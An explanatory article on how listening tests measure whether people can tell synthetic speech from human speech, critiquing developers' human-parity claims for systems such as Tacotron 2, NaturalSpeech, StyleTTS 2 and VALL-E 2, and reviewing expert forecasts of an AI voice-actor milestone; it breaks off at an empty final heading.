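# Human Inability to Detect Synthetic Speech as a Capability Threshold

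## What a listening test measures

Synthetic speech is machine-generated speech audio. It can be a voice clone, which imitates a specific real person from a sample of their voice, or a generic AI voice, which imitates nobody in particular. Synthetic speech was good enough for wide commercial use long before it could pass for human. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, calls the recent gain in naturalness a step change because listeners may now believe they are hearing a real person, which makes it possible to mislead them.

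Researchers test whether people can detect synthetic speech by playing them real recordings and synthetic clips and asking which is which. The results interest forecasters, who want milestones they can date, and people who write safety rules for AI developers, who want a signal for when to add protection. The point at which people can no longer tell the difference looks like a candidate for both uses. How good a candidate it is depends on what the experiments measure, which varies between listening tests.

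### How machines produce a voice

King describes the usual commercial text-to-speech design as a chain of steps. A front-end works out how to say the text, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine"; an acoustic model predicts what the speech should sound like; and a waveform generator turns that prediction into audio. The process is hard because text doesn't fully specify how it should be spoken. A person can say "I like apples" with the stress on any of the three words, and a system that averages over the possibilities may produce a rendering that no human would utter. Newer systems pick one rendering at random from the range that their training data suggest, which makes the output more likely to be something a person might say, but less predictable. Because the same system produces both good and bad takes, a researcher who keeps the best of five is testing something different from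 one who keeps the first.

Voice conversion takes one person's speech and outputs the same utterance in another person's voice, so a human performer supplies the words and can supply much of the delivery.

Voice cloning, in King's usage, means building a synthetic voice from a relatively small amount of the target's speech. Engineers can use that speech to build or adjust the system, or they can leave the system unchanged and give it a sample at the moment of synthesis, which is called zero-shot cloning. How small the sample must be is a matter of convention. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) note in their survey *Voice Cloning* that researchers use the term inconsistently, and they propose an upper limit of five minutes for "few-shot" cloning because longer recordings are hard to get in real life. Much shorter samples are now standard in the laboratory. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes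 a widely used benchmark in which the system gets a reference clip of about three seconds. Software scores the output for correct words and similarity to the reference voice, so a top score does not show how a human listener would judge the clip. A listening result for clones built from several minutes of clean studio speech is also weak evidence about clones built from three seconds.

### Natural, human, or this particular person

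Experimenters ask listeners whether a clip sounds natural, whether a machine produced it, and whether the voice belongs to a certain person. A synthetic clip can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another.

Naturalness is a vague impression. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for people who review papers in the field, call the concept underspecified and complain that authors report "naturalness" when they had asked listeners something else. The wording of the instructions matters. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test protocol for text-to-speech in Pashto, has listeners rate how natural the speech sounds, "as if from a native target-language speaker", and tells them to disregard mispronunciations. This is sensible for an engineer who measures pronunciation separately, but it excludes a cue that might reveal a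 machine on the telephone.

The question of whether a machine produced a clip has a right answer, and how natural the clip sounds to the listener is only one clue to it. Listeners may suspect a clip that sounds perfectly natural because the experimenter has warned them about fakes. They may also mistake a real person reading stiffly into a cheap microphone for a machine.

To judge whether a voice sounds like a particular person, a listener needs a recording of that person or a memory of their voice. A clone can sound human without sounding like its target. This judgment does not apply to a generic AI voice, which does not imitate a particular person.

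*ASVspoof 2019* (2019), a public collection of genuine and faked speech for research on voice authentication, included an experiment that asked human listeners two questions separately. Participants imagined working in a bank's customer service centre. In one task they heard a single utterance and judged whether a human or a machine had produced it. In the other they heard a caller and a stored recording of the customer the caller claimed to be, and judged whether the two voices matched. The caller could be the real customer, a fake of the customer, or a different real person. Experiments should include the last group because it shows how often listeners confuse two real people, and without that rate nobody can tell how much a clone adds to that confusion.

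### The formats

The most common listening test in speech engineering is the mean opinion score. Listeners hear one clip at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The experimenter averages the ratings and does not ask listeners whether the voice is synthetic. The test is cheap to run on a small scale. *PashtoTTS-Bench*, for example, aims for sixteen native speakers and fifty sentences, and treats results from fewer raters as preliminary. Cooper and colleagues warn that scores from different papers or separate tests are not comparable, because the context of a test shifts the ratings. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate text-to-speech, scores also bunch together as quality rises and hide differences that listeners could hear. If synthetic clips and real recordings both average 4.5, the voices may be equally good, or the scale may be failing to capture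 a difference.

A side-by-side comparison can pick up smaller differences than single ratings, which makes it useful when those ratings are already near the top of the scale. *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-speech systems, describes the usual version, in which listeners hear clips A and B and rate their relative naturalness from −3 (A is much worse) to +3 (A is much better). This still measures preference, and opposite preferences can cancel out. If half the listeners clearly prefer the real recording and the other half clearly prefer the synthetic one, the average is zero even though every listener heard a difference.

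In a real-or-synthetic classification test, listeners either label single clips as real or synthetic, or hear a pair and pick out the fake. These two versions give very different results for the same audio. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) recruited 529 people to listen to one English and one Mandarin speaker, along with synthetic versions of both from a generator that is now several years old. Participants who heard single clips were right 70.35% of the time, while those who heard the real and synthetic versions of the same sentence together picked out the fake 85.59% of the time. Mai and colleagues call the paired version unrealistic, since someone who takes a suspicious call is unlikely to have a genuine recording of the caller saying the same words. Reporting only that listeners detect 86% of fakes would be accurate for the paired version but would omit the lower single-clip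 result.

Same-or-different-speaker tests measure whether two voices sound like the same person. Listeners hear two clips and either say whether one person spoke both, as in the bank scenario, or rate the likeness on a five-point scale. A listener who gives a clone a high rating may still have thought it was an excellent machine copy, so the rating does not show that the clone passed for human.

### Separating a good ear from a suspicious one

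Researchers usually report classification results as a percentage correct. This figure depends both on how well a listener hears the difference between real and synthetic speech and on how readily the listener calls a recording fake. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

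Each clip gives the listener an impression of how machine-like it sounds. Synthetic clips sound more machine-like on average, but both kinds vary, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The listener sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "synthetic" whenever the impression exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of synthetic clips the listener calls synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of real clips the listener calls synthetic. Lowering the criterion raises both rates. The hit rate rises without the false alarm rate rising too only if the listener gets better at telling the two kinds apart or the synthetic speech becomes less realistic.

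Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

and bias, written c, is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

The function z turns a proportion into a point on a standard bell curve. That proportion of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point. The value of z is the point's distance from the middle in standard deviations, and it is negative if the point is left of the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

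It is easy to see why the subtraction works. Let the curve for synthetic clips have its peak at S, the curve for real clips its peak at R, and the criterion lie at k, all in standard deviations. Then z(hit rate) equals S − k and z(false alarm rate) equals R − k. Subtract one from the other and k drops out, which leaves S − R, the distance between the peaks. That distance is d′. The formula for c comes to k − (S + R)/2, the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the peaks. A d′ of 0 means that the listener does not separate the two kinds of clip at all. A c of 0 means no leaning, and a negative c means a leaning towards "synthetic". (Some experimenters count a real voice called real as the hit. That leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.)

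Take two listeners who each hear 100 synthetic and 100 real clips.

| | Listener A | Listener B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.52 | 0.25 |
| d′ | about 1.05 | about 1.03 |
| c | 0 | about −0.77 |

A and B hear the difference between real and synthetic voices about equally well, but B doubts most real voices. As a result, B catches more fakes, 90 to A's 70, but is less accurate overall. If the experimenter had played only synthetic clips, B would have looked like an expert. Wixted (2026) notes in *Signal Detection Theory* that testing only one kind of item is still a surprisingly common mistake in psychology. The difference between A and B would matter a good deal outside the laboratory. If ten of every thousand calls were synthetic, A would catch seven and wrongly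 suspect 297 genuine callers, while B would catch nine and wrongly suspect 594.

The same arithmetic partly explains the gap between results for single clips and pairs. Mai and colleagues report that participants who heard one clip at a time called 73% of the fakes fake and about 32% of the real clips fake, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.07. Picking the fake out of a pair is easier than labelling one clip, even for the same listener. In signal detection theory, the expected share correct for pairs is the area under the bell curve to the left of d′ divided by the square root of 2. That gives about 78% here, but the listeners got almost 86% right. Pooling the answers of many people, some more suspicious than others, tends to lower d′ a little, but much of the remaining gap probably comes from the material. The two clips in a pair contained the same sentence, so listeners could compare them word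 by word. Because listeners must choose one clip as the fake, the paired test also does not show whether they tend to doubt real voices.

d′ has its own weak points. It is free of bias only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide, an assumption that plain yes-or-no answers cannot check, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain. It also breaks down at the extremes. A listener who catches ten fakes out of ten has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite; a common repair is to count that as 9.5 out of ten. With so few clips each, individual scores are rough, and the average over many listeners deserves more trust than any one of them.

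### Why "no better than chance" is not enough

If an experiment yields an average d′ close to 0 and the usual statistical test finds no significant difference from 0, the result means only that the data do not provide strong evidence that listeners can tell synthetic speech from human speech. There may be no difference worth mentioning, or the experiment may have been too small or too noisy to find one. Some researchers conclude from such a result that listeners cannot tell the two apart, an inference that *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. Accepting this inference rewards bad experiments, because the fewer listeners a researcher recruits, the easier it becomes to claim that synthetic speech is indistinguishable from human speech.

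The rule can also classify nearly equal results differently. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports a d′ for voice clones of 0.10 in one experiment (p = 0.100) and 0.13 in the next (p = 0.018). With the conventional cut-off at p = 0.05, only the second result is significant.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. An equivalence test can show that any difference is too small to matter, although no experiment can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and this figure is the equivalence bound. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a standard introduction for psychologists, sets out the procedure. The researcher sets a lower and an upper bound, then tries to reject both the assumption that the true difference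 is at or below the lower bound and the assumption that it is at or above the upper bound. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the difference is treated as practically zero. Equivalently, the researcher can check that the whole 90% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) lies between the bounds.

A hypothetical example shows how testing for significance and testing for equivalence can lead to different conclusions. In this example, a d′ between −0.2 and +0.2 counts as equivalent to zero, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A study with ten listeners finds an average of 0.10, with a 90% interval from about −0.19 to 0.39. The result is neither significantly above zero nor equivalent to zero, so the study is inconclusive. A study with 400 listeners finds the same average, with an interval from about 0.06 to 0.14. This result is significantly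 above zero, so listeners do hear a difference, but it falls within the equivalence bounds, so the difference is too small to matter. The larger study therefore supports the claim that the voices are indistinguishable in practice. Someone who looked only at significance would wrongly conclude that the smaller study supported this claim and the larger one contradicted it.

Tomek and colleagues say that no universal rule exists for setting the bound and that the choice depends on the consequences of the result. An unbiased listener with a d′ of 0.2 is right about 54% of the time on single clips, and one with a d′ of 0.5 about 60% of the time. Someone worried about fraud might reasonably say that 60% accuracy protects nobody and accept the wider bound. A researcher who wants to know whether a voice has any audible sign of being synthetic would want a narrower one. Narrower bounds require more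 participants: by Lakens's figures, comparing the averages of two separate groups takes 108 people in each group for a bound of 0.4 standard deviations, 429 for 0.2, and 1,713 for 0.1. Researchers have to set the bound before collecting data, since afterwards anyone can pick one that the interval happens to fit.

The lower bound concerns the odd possibility of a d′ clearly below zero, which would mean that listeners label synthetic clips human more often than they label real recordings human. They would be hearing a difference but mistaking which is which. If the concern is only whether people can catch fakes, the upper bound is enough, and Lakens describes a one-sided version of the test for this purpose.

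Passing an equivalence test does not compensate for a weak experiment. Cooper and colleagues want reviewers to check that a listening test was rigorous enough before they accept that two systems are "equivalent", and point out that difficult sentences and paired comparisons can expose differences that opinion scores miss. Recruiting more listeners does not make up for testing too few voices, either. If four hundred people all hear the same five clones, the result is precise only for those five. A claim that synthetic speech is "indistinguishable" therefore needs to specify the voices, the listeners, the task and the equivalence bound.

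### What turns a measurement into a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, defined in advance, that should change a forecast or trigger a safeguard when crossed. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. A listening result needs three additions before it can serve as such a threshold.

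The threshold needs a more precise definition than "people can no longer tell," for the reasons above. A usable definition might be that average d′ lies below 0.2 for clones built from at most ten seconds of speech, played one at a time over a telephone line to adults who do not know the speaker. If the listeners were the speaker's parents instead, the date of crossing could move by years.

A capability threshold needs a test that other people can repeat. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. Developers commonly use model capability as a proxy for these thresholds. Mean opinion scores are poorly suited to this because they are not comparable from one test to the next. Classification works better if the experimenters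 publish the clips, the instructions and both error rates. A later team can then test the old clips alongside new ones to see whether the synthetic speech has improved or listeners have only become more suspicious.

A capability threshold also needs a consequence. For a forecaster, this may be only a rule, written in advance, for how much a crossing should change an estimate, while a developer has a duty to act. A version of Anthropic's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) ties its Capability Thresholds to Required Safeguards. It separately lists capabilities that may call for stronger protection but for which the company could not yet specify thresholds or safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic will continue to assess these capabilities and leave their thresholds to a later version.

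## Developers' claims of human parity, 2017 to 2026

Companies and universities that build text-to-speech systems have announced human-level speech several times since 2017. Each time, the developers were in effect claiming to have crossed a capability threshold, but they set the threshold themselves, and most set a new one.

### Four announcements

Google trained Tacotron 2 on 24.6 hours of recordings of one professional speaker. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on 100 sentences that the system had not seen in training. At least eight people on an online rating service scored each clip from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The synthetic clips averaged 4.53 and the speaker's own recordings 4.58. Shen and colleagues called the scores comparable and described the speech as difficult to tell from a real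 person's. They did not define parity or ask raters to say which clips were real.

They also ran a side-by-side test with 800 ratings of 100 pairs. On a scale from −3 to +3, the synthetic versions averaged −0.27, with a margin of error of 0.155, so raters had a small but statistically significant preference for the recordings. In their comments, raters mostly blamed occasional mispronunciations.

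In *NaturalSpeech*, Microsoft researchers Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022) defined a system as human-level on a given set of test sentences if its quality scores do not differ statistically significantly from those of the matching recordings. They considered single ratings too insensitive for this and asked for side-by-side ratings from native speakers. Their own test used 50 sentences and 20 judges, and again a single voice, the narrator of LJSpeech, a public collection of about 24 hours of audiobook clips. NaturalSpeech averaged −0.01 against the recordings (p = 0.69), which met the definition. Tacotron 2's side-by-side result from 2017 would not have met it.

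The test format affected the result for VITS, an earlier system. On single ratings, VITS scored 4.49 against 4.52 for the recordings, which is not a significant difference. Compared side by side with the recordings, it scored −0.19, which is significant (p = 0.0003). This also supports the case for NaturalSpeech, because a test that could detect a gap of 0.19 in one system would probably have detected a similar gap in the other. The true average preference against NaturalSpeech was therefore likely small. But Tan and colleagues set no equivalence bound, and a noisier test would make their definition easier to meet.

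According to a footnote, the judges left out human recordings with strange rhythms. When Tan and colleagues included them, NaturalSpeech scored +0.09, better than the human recordings. Leaving them out was the stricter choice, but "human" in these tests still means a particular set of clips, some of them not very good.

In *StyleTTS 2*, Li, Han and colleagues (2023) at Columbia University concluded that their system surpasses human recordings on LJSpeech and matches them on VCTK, a collection of short clips from 109 speakers with various accents. They recruited native English speakers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The tests used 80 sentences, and five to ten people rated each set of clips. In side-by-side comparisons on a scale from −6 to +6, listeners preferred the synthetic version by an average of 0.28 on LJSpeech (p = 0.021).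 The average on VCTK was −0.02 (p = 0.63).

They also suggest that the human recordings may have scored lower in the first result because LJSpeech consists of audiobook fragments, and a narrator's delivery can sound odd out of context. Human speech also varies more than the system's output did, which may have lowered the human score further. Both results are for voices they had trained the system on. When they gave it three seconds of a new speaker's voice, it scored 4.15 for naturalness, against 4.60 for real speech.

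*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), another Microsoft project, claimed parity for this harder task of zero-shot cloning. Its definition of parity requires the clone to score better than the real recordings on naturalness, similarity to the target speaker and robustness, measured by counting the errors that speech recognition software made when transcribing the audio. Twenty native speakers of American English did the ratings. For LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, they judged one clip from each of 40 speakers. The clones scored 4.61 out of 5 for similarity and the real recordings 4.13. In side-by-side comparisons of naturalness, the clones scored 0.03 higher than the real recordings, but the paper gives no margin of error for this figure. A variant that generates speech in larger steps scored 0.17 lower than the real recordings.

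Raters scored the clones as more similar to the speaker than the speaker's own recordings. They compared each clip with the sample from which the system had worked, and VALL-E 2 tends to copy the sample's emotion and acoustics along with the voice. A second real recording by the same reader may differ in both. Speaker recognition software gave the real recordings a higher similarity score (0.78) than the clones (at most 0.69).

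For VCTK, Chen and colleagues used 60 speakers and varied the length of the sample. These are the similarity scores:

| Length of sample | Real recordings | VALL-E 2 (two variants) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.47 | 4.42 and 4.47 |
| 5 seconds | 4.53 | 4.28 and 4.14 |
| 10 seconds | 4.74 | 3.95 and 4.26 |

The claim of parity on VCTK rests on the three-second samples, where the better variant tied with the recordings. With longer samples, the real speakers scored higher and the clones lower, perhaps because the raters had more of the speaker's voice to compare with. Someone who knows the speaker has heard far more than ten seconds of it. Robustness also depended on choosing among takes. With three-second samples and one take per sentence, the system made errors on 0.9% of words at best, against 0.3% for the recordings. The error rate fell to zero when Chen and colleagues generated five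 takes and let software choose the best.

VCTK was an easy test of naturalness. The original VALL-E, which Chen and colleagues set out to improve on, also outscored the real recordings at all three sample lengths.

### Why listeners could still spot the speech

If listeners prefer synthetic clips to real ones on average, they must be hearing some difference. The +0.28 score for StyleTTS 2 on LJSpeech therefore counts against the idea that people could not tell it from the recordings. The VALL-E 2 definition has the same problem, because listeners would be able to tell real speech from a system that clearly beat it on naturalness. A listener who learned that the smoother version is usually synthetic could use that to identify fakes. Several of Li and colleagues' raters found the clips hard to tell apart, but one called the differences "sometimes noticeable, often subtle" and another complained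 that some clips sounded like an actor at an audition.

In all four projects, raters judged quality, naturalness or likeness, but never had to decide whether a clip was human or synthetic. Even when a side-by-side score was near zero, raters may have heard a difference and not minded it.

Short sentences also give a system few chances to make an error. Shen and colleagues manually checked Tacotron 2 on a further set of 100 sentences and found mispronunciations in 6 and unnatural prosody, such as stress on the wrong syllable, in 23. If the prosody faults were independent, about 93% of ten-sentence passages would contain at least one. The average rating for isolated sentences stays high despite such faults, but a single bad sentence can make someone listening to a whole phone call suspicious. Tan and colleagues listed expressive and long-form audiobook voices as future work, and Li and colleagues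 called for tests with longer context.

The test sentences were also close to the training material. Shen and colleagues concede that recurring patterns and words shared by the two sets could have inflated their score. When they tried Tacotron 2 on 37 news headlines, it averaged 4.15.

The claims also don't agree very well with each other. Li and colleagues obtained NaturalSpeech clips from its developers and found that listeners preferred StyleTTS 2 to them by 1.07 points. Since StyleTTS 2 beat the human recordings by only 0.28, NaturalSpeech should sit roughly 0.8 below the recordings on that scale, or about 0.4 on the scale from −3 to +3. Tan and colleagues had measured a gap of 0.01. Preferences from separate tests need not add up exactly, but these results suggest that NaturalSpeech, which matched human recordings in Tan and colleagues' test, would have lost to them in Li and colleagues'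 test.

### How the other systems in a test shift the scores

Single ratings vary even more between laboratories. Both teams published opinion scores for LJSpeech recordings and for VITS:

| | Test of NaturalSpeech (2022) | Test of StyleTTS 2 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 4.58 | 3.81 |
| The team's own system | 4.56 | 3.83 |
| VITS | 4.43 | 3.34 |

The set of systems that raters heard changed over the year, and the raters, sentences and instructions may have changed too, but the narrator did not get worse.

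Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) isolated the effect of that last factor in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. Range-equalizing bias is listeners' tendency to use the whole rating scale, however good or bad the clips are. They started from an older test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 sources of speech together, mostly synthesis systems but also some real people. They then recruited 200 new listeners, all native English speakers, and had separate groups rate only the top 93, 46, 23 or 11 sources.

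In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a score of 1. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many 1s, and the lowest-ranked system's score fell by 1.28 points. Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave high scores more often than low ones. But the 1.28-point drop is many times larger than the 0.05-point gap on which Tacotron 2's claim rested.

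The top 11 systems, counting five that were natural human speech, form 55 pairs. Only two of those pairs differed significantly in the original test, but 25 did when the 11 were tested alone. A wide range of quality in a test therefore brings the scores of the best systems and real speech closer together, so a developer can make a good system look closer to human, without improving it, by adding poor systems to the comparison.

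Cooper and Yamagishi's instructions also show that opinion tests have little to do with detection. The researchers told listeners that all the voices were computer-generated, although some were human, and asked only how good each one sounded.

Their last example is Tacotron 2, which scored 4.53 in the original paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They stress that these scores are not comparable, because the listeners, sentences and training data all changed. Still, they suspect that the presence of newer rival systems lowered its score.

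In their 2025 guide for reviewers, Cooper and colleagues conclude that developers comparing their system with a rival's should include both in the same listening test instead of quoting the rival's published score. They also warn that raters' preference for a particular speaker can be mistaken for a difference in naturalness.

### The developers' case

The tests worked for telling developers whether a new design was better than the last one. Shen and colleagues trained all the systems in their comparison on the same data, and argue that the relative scores are meaningful even if the absolute ones are inflated. Two older methods that Google had used in its products scored 3.49 and 4.17, a version of WaveNet scored 4.34, and Tacotron 2 scored 4.53. Tan and colleagues removed the components of NaturalSpeech one at a time and concluded that each was worth keeping, because the side-by-side score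 fell by 0.06 to 0.12. Developers ask such questions constantly, and twenty raters can answer them for much less than the cost of a detection experiment with hundreds of listeners. *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper, 2025) still calls listening tests costly and time-consuming, and describes how researchers are turning to software that predicts the ratings.

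Detection results support developers' claims that synthetic speech is improving, but not that it has reached human parity. In an online listening game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), players caught about 75% of fakes from the older family of designs that includes Tacotron 2, 66% from the family that includes VALL-E, and 61% from commercial systems.

The developers also qualified their claims more than their papers' titles suggest. Tan and colleagues wrote that they did not mean their system could surpass or replace humans, and Chen and colleagues limited their conclusion to two collections of recordings. Other people can easily leave out such limits when they repeat the claims. *Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech* (2025), an earlier version of *Position*, criticises how the field evaluates speech, but it describes the output of modern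 systems as "increasingly natural, expressive, and human-indistinguishable" without naming the listeners or the task.

### An outside comparison in 2025

Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge and Newcastle provided more independent evidence by testing other people's systems. *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, their paper at the speech technology conference Interspeech 2025, compared voice clones from the company ElevenLabs with clones from two open systems, StyleTTS 2 and XTTS-v2. All three systems ranked high on a public leaderboard in October 2024. The researchers gave each system 15 seconds of speech from each of three people, two British and one American, and used the default settings.

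In each trial, listeners rated six versions of an utterance from 0 to 100: a real recording, the three clones, the real recording with its pitch variation cut to 30%, and a deliberately bad clip to mark the bottom of the scale. Twenty-eight native speakers of British English rated naturalness, and 27 others rated similarity to the original speaker. ElevenLabs was the only system whose ratings did not differ significantly from those of the real recordings on either measure (p = 0.31 for naturalness and 0.097 for similarity). Bakkouche and colleagues told the naturalness raters to give the hidden real recording the highest mark, which gave them a reason to look for it and made the task closer to a detection test than any the developers ran.

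The statistics are weaker than they look. Six versions make fifteen pairwise comparisons, and Bakkouche and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Dividing the corrected values by fifteen gives about 0.02 for naturalness and 0.006 for similarity, so either comparison would have been significant on its own. The correction is a sensible guard against false differences, but it also makes it easier to claim that there is no difference. Cooper and colleagues warn reviewers that it can limit a test's power to detect real differences. Including a very bad clip in every trial may also have pushed the ratings of the good ones closer together, and the study used only three speakers. The clips were also short, though the paper gives their length as three seconds in one place and about twelve in another.

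StyleTTS 2 scored clearly below human speech here, two years after its developers declared it human-level. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues made their claim for speakers in the training data, and their own test on unfamiliar speakers had already shown a gap. Bakkouche and colleagues add that the system was trained mainly on American voices, which probably hurt its imitation of British ones.

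The real human recordings with flattened pitch scored about as low on naturalness as the XTTS-v2 clones. Accent also mattered, since the British listeners rated the American speaker's unaltered recordings as less natural than those of the two British speakers.

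## The 2016 forecast that machines would match a voice actor

In 2016, before developers began to announce human-level speech in 2017, a survey of AI researchers described a threshold for it and forecast when machines would reach it. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, ran the survey in May and June with academics at Oxford and Yale. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* is best known for its forecasts of when machines will outdo people at everything, but it also covers 32 narrower milestones, including folding laundry, winning at poker and reading aloud.

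### The wording and the numbers

To meet the milestone, an AI system had to "take a written passage and output a recording that can't be distinguished from a ...". The system could use a generic voice, since it did not have to imitate any particular actor.

Respondents forecast when the task would become feasible. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that they were told to count a task as feasible if a lab with top-level resources could do it within a year if it chose to, and to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The milestone can therefore be met without anyone making a recording or playing it to an expert.

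Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones at random, and 43 people answered this one. Some were asked how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their median answers were 5, 10 and 15 years. The others were asked for the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median answers were 50%, 90% and 99%. Both groups therefore gave a 50% chance by 2026. This agreement supports the forecast, because the two ways of asking often produced different results. For a machine-made song reaching the US top 40, the group asked for years gave a 50% chance within ten years, while the group asked for chances gave only 27.5%.

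These medians come from only 43 people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up survey, reports that 24 of them gave a number of years and 19 gave probabilities. Among the 24, estimates of the time until a 50% chance ranged from 3 to 50 years.

The headline figure in the 2017 paper is 9 years. Instead of taking a median of the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the point where the average crossed 50%, which was in 2025.

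Both estimates of the even-odds date have now passed. The forecast would not be wrong if machines still fell short, because respondents thought failure by that date was as likely as success. Those who gave years put the chance of success at 90% by 2031.

### The same question in later surveys

In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked a new sample of conference authors about the same task. They kept its description but asked when someone would have "achieved and made public" the result, because an observer can check that more easily than feasibility. This condition is harder to meet, since a lab must do the work and publish it, yet the 38 respondents expected it slightly sooner than the 2016 respondents had expected feasibility. Among the 20 who gave years, the median estimates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 1, 3 and 10 years, and at least one person gave zero years for a 50% chance.

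Zhang and colleagues combined the answers by averaging everyone's curves, the method used in 2016, and separately by taking the median of the numbers that set each curve's shape, which gives outliers less influence.

| Chance of reaching the milestone | 2016 answers, average of curves | 2019 answers, average of curves | 2016 answers, median shape | 2019 answers, median shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
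| 25% | 2020.6 | 2021.2 | 2022.7 | 2023.1 |
| 50% | 2025.4 | 2023.2 | 2025.8 | 2024.8 |
| 75% | 2031.7 | 2027.2 | 2029.8 | 2027.0 |

The even-odds date moved forward by one or two years between the two surveys, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). Among the eight people who answered the item in both years, the date moved three years later by the median method and more than three years earlier by the averaging method. The data are too limited to show whether researchers had changed their minds about synthetic speech.

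AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, with the same definition of "feasible" and at most small edits to the tasks. The 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 respondents and about 250 answers per task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the few tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. Reading aloud is not among them, so respondents gave it at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033. For tasks in both rounds, the expected date moved an average of one year earlier between 2022 and 2023.

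The 2023 survey repeated the question, but the forecast it produced could not show whether machines had already passed the test. The organisers kept every 2016 task, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. They fitted the answers with a type of curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the combined forecast would have placed the milestone in the future even if most respondents had believed that machines could already read like an actor.

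### Levermore's verdict in 2023

Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities tried to determine which of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey had been met. Because "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work, Levermore (2023) compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, about six and a half years after it. He marked ten milestones as met and 22, including reading aloud, as not met.

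Levermore counted only what labs had disclosed, and said this probably made his total too low. The rule is sensible for a scorer who cannot see inside companies, but it credits labs only for what they have shown, not for everything they could do. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reading like a voice actor might already be feasible, but that they knew of nobody who had tested it. Levermore's verdict is consistent with theirs. Microsoft had claimed human-level quality for NaturalSpeech by then, but had not asked experts to pick out the machine.

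The verdict on this one milestone, out of 32, noticeably affects Levermore's overall result. He gave the respondents a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. For reading aloud, the 10% and 50% dates were five and a half years apart, and Levermore rounded the probability down to 10%. Because he marked the milestone as unmet, it added 0.01 to the total before averaging. If he had marked it as met, it would have added 0.81 and raised the overall score to about 0.24, barely better than always saying 50%.

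Levermore called his judgments "somewhat subjective" and thought the true number of milestones met could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He and Zhang and colleagues disagree even about one of the easier cases, outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games. Zhang and colleagues count it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 system, but Levermore marked it as not met three years later. A phrase like "can't be distinguished" leaves much more room for disagreement than Atari games, which produce numerical scores.

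His results table also changes the claim by listing the item as "Read aloud better than humans", although the label for the transcription task is "as well as humans". Listeners who prefer a machine's reading, as they did with StyleTTS 2, are hearing a difference between it and a human's.

Askable Labs (2026) took 100 emotional passages from recorded interviews and had 17 text-to-speech systems speak the same words. In about 15,200 comparisons, raters preferred eight of the systems to the human recordings overall, and the four leading systems also beat the humans on naturalness. This is evidence for Levermore's version of the milestone, though the humans were interviewees, often with poor microphones, and not voice actors. It is not evidence for the original version, because raters could hear differences. They often complained about the human clips' muffled sound and background noise, which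 lost the humans votes. One rater compared a human clip to a bad phone line but added that it "sounded exactly like a real person".

### Has a machine passed since then?

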